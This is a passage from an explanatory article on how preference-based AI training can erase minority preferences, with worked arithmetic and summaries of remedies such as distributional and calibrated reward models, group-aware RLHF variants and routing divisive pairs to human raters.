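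Averaging over many texts can also hide losses. If a simulated annotator sides with one group on half of the disputed texts and with the other group on the rest, it agrees equally with both on average. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could conceal differences between Black and Asian annotators, for example. Their evidence counts against a general demographic bias in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the labels preserve disagreement.

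Models agree less with people on texts that people disagree about, partly for arithmetic reasons. When people split evenly over a yes-or-no label, any single label matches only half of them. Even a model that always chose the majority's label would therefore agree with a smaller share of people on disputed texts.

People with minority preferences need not belong to any recognizable group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If 30% of people are in the minority on each of these, and the three preferences are independent, about 66% are in the minority on at least one.

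### Keeping the minority's votes

The simplest remedy is to keep every vote instead of only the majority label, but a reward model that gives each reply a single score makes little use of the extra information. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of replies that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Standard models scored 0.40 to 0.49, even when trained on every vote. Their own models, which predict a distribution of scores for each reply, scored 0.58 to 0.65 and predicted which reply people preferred about as well as the standard models did.

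A developer could use such a model to find divisive pairs and leave them out of training. The new model then wouldn't learn to overrule the minority on those pairs, but it wouldn't learn what the minority wants either. Keeping the pairs is not enough if later training shifts a 70–30 preference further toward the majority, so the training objective also has to preserve the split.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids much of that sharpening by learning several reward functions. The share of reward functions that score a reply higher should match the share of people who prefer it. With ten reward functions, seven would score the short reply higher and three the long one. A developer can train a separate model on each, and choosing among the ten models at random would preserve the 70–30 split even if each model always gave the reply its reward function scores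 higher. The method needs no demographic labels, so it can represent minority opinions within a group.

Other methods model known groups separately. MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group and trains the new model to help whichever group is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when that group is a minority. Its alternative, which learns what the groups' preferences have in common, raised the win rate by up to 20%. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's data, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, and trains it further on the minority group's data.

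The reference model may also need adjusting. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this model can already favour the majority, and uses separate reference models for majority and minority users. In the first example, even with human votes, a reference model that gave the short reply 70% of the time would raise that reply's final share from 84.5% to 92.7%.

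Separate models for demographic groups would not help the two groups that each split 70–30, because each model would learn to prefer the short reply. Modelling individuals could help, and the Japanese students' results suggest that a few of a person's own ratings are more useful than a profile. Developers would need to collect those ratings from real people.

Some preferences go unrecorded because none of the candidate replies reflects them. If both replies are long, for example, someone who wants a short answer can't choose one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the replies in existing preference datasets are too similar for common training methods to learn how people's preferences differ, even when the replies come from several models. The researchers therefore collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, in which people around the world judged deliberately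 varied replies.

Developers could also let simulated annotators handle easy pairs and send divisive ones to people. Nakamura and colleagues propose this for text classification, using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. With preferences, though, models may agree with each other when people don't. If three simulated annotators each independently choose the short reply 95% of the time, they will be unanimous on 86% of such pairs. Three people drawn from the 70–30 population would be unanimous on only 37%. Most of the pairs that need human judgment would therefore never reach a person, unless the developer also sends people a random sample of the pairs the models agree on.
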